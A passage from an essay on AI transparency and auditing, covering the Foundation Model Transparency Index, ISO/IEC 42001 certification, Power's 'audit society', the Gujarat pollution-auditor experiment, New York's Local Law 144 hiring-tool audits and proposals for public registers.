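The method partly explains both the rise and the fall. In 2024, companies could reveal new information in their reports to the index, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the researchers replaced many of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only two.

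Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much work a company is willing to put into it. The index gives points for disclosing information whether or not the information is correct, so a company that published a wrong energy figure in the right form would presumably get the point.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Such overlap can inflate an accuracy figure, as it did for the ranking tool. The law mostly did not require these disclosures when the researchers scored them, so low scores on such items are not breaches. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and the next edition should show whether AB 2013 and the EU template have improved disclosure.

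Comparing the scores with the same companies' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates reveals little, because the result depends heavily on IBM. Google Cloud and Anthropic were certified by January 2025, early enough for a comparison. Google scored 41 and Anthropic 46, both close to the average and slightly lower than the year before. IBM, certified later in 2025, scored 95. The three average 61, or 44 without IBM. Three companies drawn at random from the 13 would include IBM 23 per cent of the time.

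There is no proper control group either, because OpenAI holds a certificate too, and other companies may. The certificates differ in scope, while the index scores each company's disclosures about its flagship model. At most, these numbers show that a certified company may publish nearly everything the index covers, or less than half of it.

### How checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a similar pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, audit spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors couldn't judge surgery or teaching directly, so they examined organisations' internal control systems. The organisations learned to produce records that auditors could check. Power called the result a ritual of verification. It reassured outsiders whether or not they learned much from it,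 and when an audited organisation failed, the usual response was to demand more audits.

He distinguished two ways this can go wrong. An organisation may decouple the audit from its work, so that one department satisfies the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. At the maker of the ranking tool, a compliance officer might keep an excellent file that no developer opens. Or the audit may colonise the work and change what people try to achieve. If auditors count how many letters state a reason, the developers will build a tool that always states one, and the easiest way to do that is to give it a list of plausible reasons.

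The second danger is more serious for explanations because the measurable substitute gradually replaces the purpose. New York's impact ratio began as a warning sign for investigators. Under Local Law 144, it became almost all that an audit contained, and some companies have treated it as proof of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor presented its audit as ensuring that no bias influenced its screening features.

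Vague terms encourage even well-meaning compliance officers to use stock text. An officer who has to write a "clear" or "sufficiently detailed" description can't know what an assessor will accept, so the safest choice is a paragraph that an assessor has already accepted elsewhere. The more companies do this, the less each paragraph reveals about the company that published it. Wright's students met the same problem as readers. They had to pick out the notices from among privacy policies, diversity statements and vague declarations about values, and only 31 per cent of the documents they identified as possible audit reports were audit reports.

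The audit reports that Wright and colleagues did find were mostly tables of rates and ratios with very little explanation. That suits a lawyer who has to show that every required number is there, but they judged that none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. People who write such reports know that an assessor might read them and an applicant probably won't, so they write for the assessor.

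Auditors also have a financial incentive to be lenient. An auditor under Local Law 144 must be independent of the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. One auditor's reports stated whether a tool had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report from that auditor with a fail. This is weak evidence of leniency because an employer would be unlikely to publish a report that failed its tool, but for the same reason readers can learn very little from a published pass.

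Power's account is an interpretation, and he didn't measure how often audits are empty. It also can't show whether the problem is auditing itself or how companies buy it. An experiment in India gives better evidence on that question.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. The plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years.

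| | Usual system | Experiment | Possible counterpart for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment | A public body assigns an auditor from a list |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a fixed fee | Makers pay into a common fund |
| Checks on the auditor | Few | Other technical staff repeat some of the measurements | A second team rescores some of the same applications |
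| Bonus | None | For accuracy, in the second year | For results that the second team confirms |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did. Suspiciously many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference didn't come simply from better auditors.

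Pollution from the plants also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. These plants were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate figures.

The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit, and that a regulator can fix this. But it tested the changes mostly together, so it doesn't show which had the most effect. A city that copied only the random assignment might not get the same improvement.

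How far the results carry over to AI depends on what the auditor has to measure. An engineer can return to a chimney, take another reading and compare it with a legal limit. In the rescoring test of the rejection letters, a second team can likewise close the employment gap in the same 100 applications and check whether it gets the same scores as the first. Nobody can repeat a measurement of "sufficiently transparent" in this way, so an accuracy bonus would make little sense there.

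The auditors in Gujarat also mostly failed in a different way: they reported false numbers, whereas many of the New York auditors probably reported correct numbers that measured the wrong thing. Paying an auditor from a central fund would not stop her from using the median if the rules require it. Honest reports made plants in Gujarat cleaner because a regulator could act on them, and DCWP would have been unlikely to act on such reports in its first two years as regulator.

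### What checklists are good for

Checklists are still useful. A company that has never written down what its tool is for will have to do so if an auditor checks for it, and many of the model cards above would be much better if their developers just filled in every heading. A fixed list also protects small buyers, who can't negotiate their own terms and may not know what to ask.

Requiring the same specific items of every employer makes comparison possible. Because the law prescribes the same ratios for all audits, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 of them into one dataset and show what those ratios conceal. Because the law also sets specific duties, the comptroller's staff could check for them and find 17 potential breaches where DCWP had found one. If the law had only told employers to be open about their software, neither group would have had anything to count.

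A court can also hold a written statement against whoever made it. If the maker's guide states that the letters give the decisive reasons, an employer that relied on the guide can sue, and an authority can prosecute a false declaration more easily than a failure to disclose. The drawback is that liability can discourage disclosure, as in New York, where fear of it apparently kept some audits off the web. The remedy is probably to make withholding information more expensive, with fines that companies expect to pay.

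There is also evidence that mandatory disclosure can change conduct. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008). After a federal law required larger suppliers to mail their customers an annual report on water quality, those suppliers reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Unlike an audit summary in the footer of a careers page, the report reached customers without their having to look for it, and it covered contaminants that a laboratory can measure.

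Even Local Law 144 had some effect of this kind. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because nobody audits the recruiters who took over.

The easiest improvement would be a public register. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) could check the websites of all 522 data brokers registered in California because the state requires these companies, which trade in personal information, to register. The register showed how many companies ought to have a privacy policy, so a missing policy could be treated as a finding. Gerchick and colleagues want laws like New York's to require a central collection of audits, with old versions kept. Applicants would then not have to search for audits, but the collection would still cover only the tools that employers admit are in scope. To end null compliance,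 the city would also have to make employers register the tools they consider exempt and explain why. An inspector could then pick twenty of those tools and ask to see how recruiters use the scores.
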